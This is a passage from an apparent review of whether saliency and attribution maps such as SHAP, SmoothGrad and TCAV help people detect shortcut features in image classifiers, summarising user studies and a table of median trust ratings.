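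A user who does not suspect a tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the user. The results are less clear. For integrated gradients, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But retraining alone can also change a map, and the measure does not compare two normal networks with each other. In any case, a user with only one network would have no second set of maps for comparison.

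SHAP can give credit to a blank area, a possible advantage that these tests do not cover. Suppose the network scores 1 if a tag is present and 0 otherwise, and a fifth of the background images have a tag in the same corner. With marginal sampling, hiding the blank corner of an untagged X-ray raises the average score from 0 to 0.2, so the corner gets a credit of −0.2 and appears in blue. Replacing the corner with a fixed grey that the network does not score as a tag would give it zero credit. It is unclear whether a user would notice a faint blue corner and guess the reason, and Zhou and colleagues' results on missing watermarks are not encouraging.

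*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for this ability so that researchers can compare all types of explainer. However, like the separability that Watson and colleagues measured, the score need not reflect anything a person could see in a single map.

### What people can do with a map

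People preferred the maps of ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP in those methods' own user studies, but they did not have to predict what the network would do. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants for such predictions in *Evaluating saliency map explanations for convolutional neural networks* (2020). Saliency maps helped participants notice some image features that the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

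A map that finds the evidence a network uses may still not help people make better decisions. In *Are visual explanations useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to estimate a person's age from a photograph with help from a network. Seeing the network's prediction made the estimates more accurate. Adding a visual explanation, even a random one, did not significantly change people's accuracy or their trust in the network. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images.

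Adebayo and colleagues ran their own study to see whether explanations help people reject a defective network. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale went from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the network might rely on a shortcut and others did not. The attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions show the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median answers:

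| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the defective network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people became less confident in the network but did not reject it. Adding a warning did not lower the median further. Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test.
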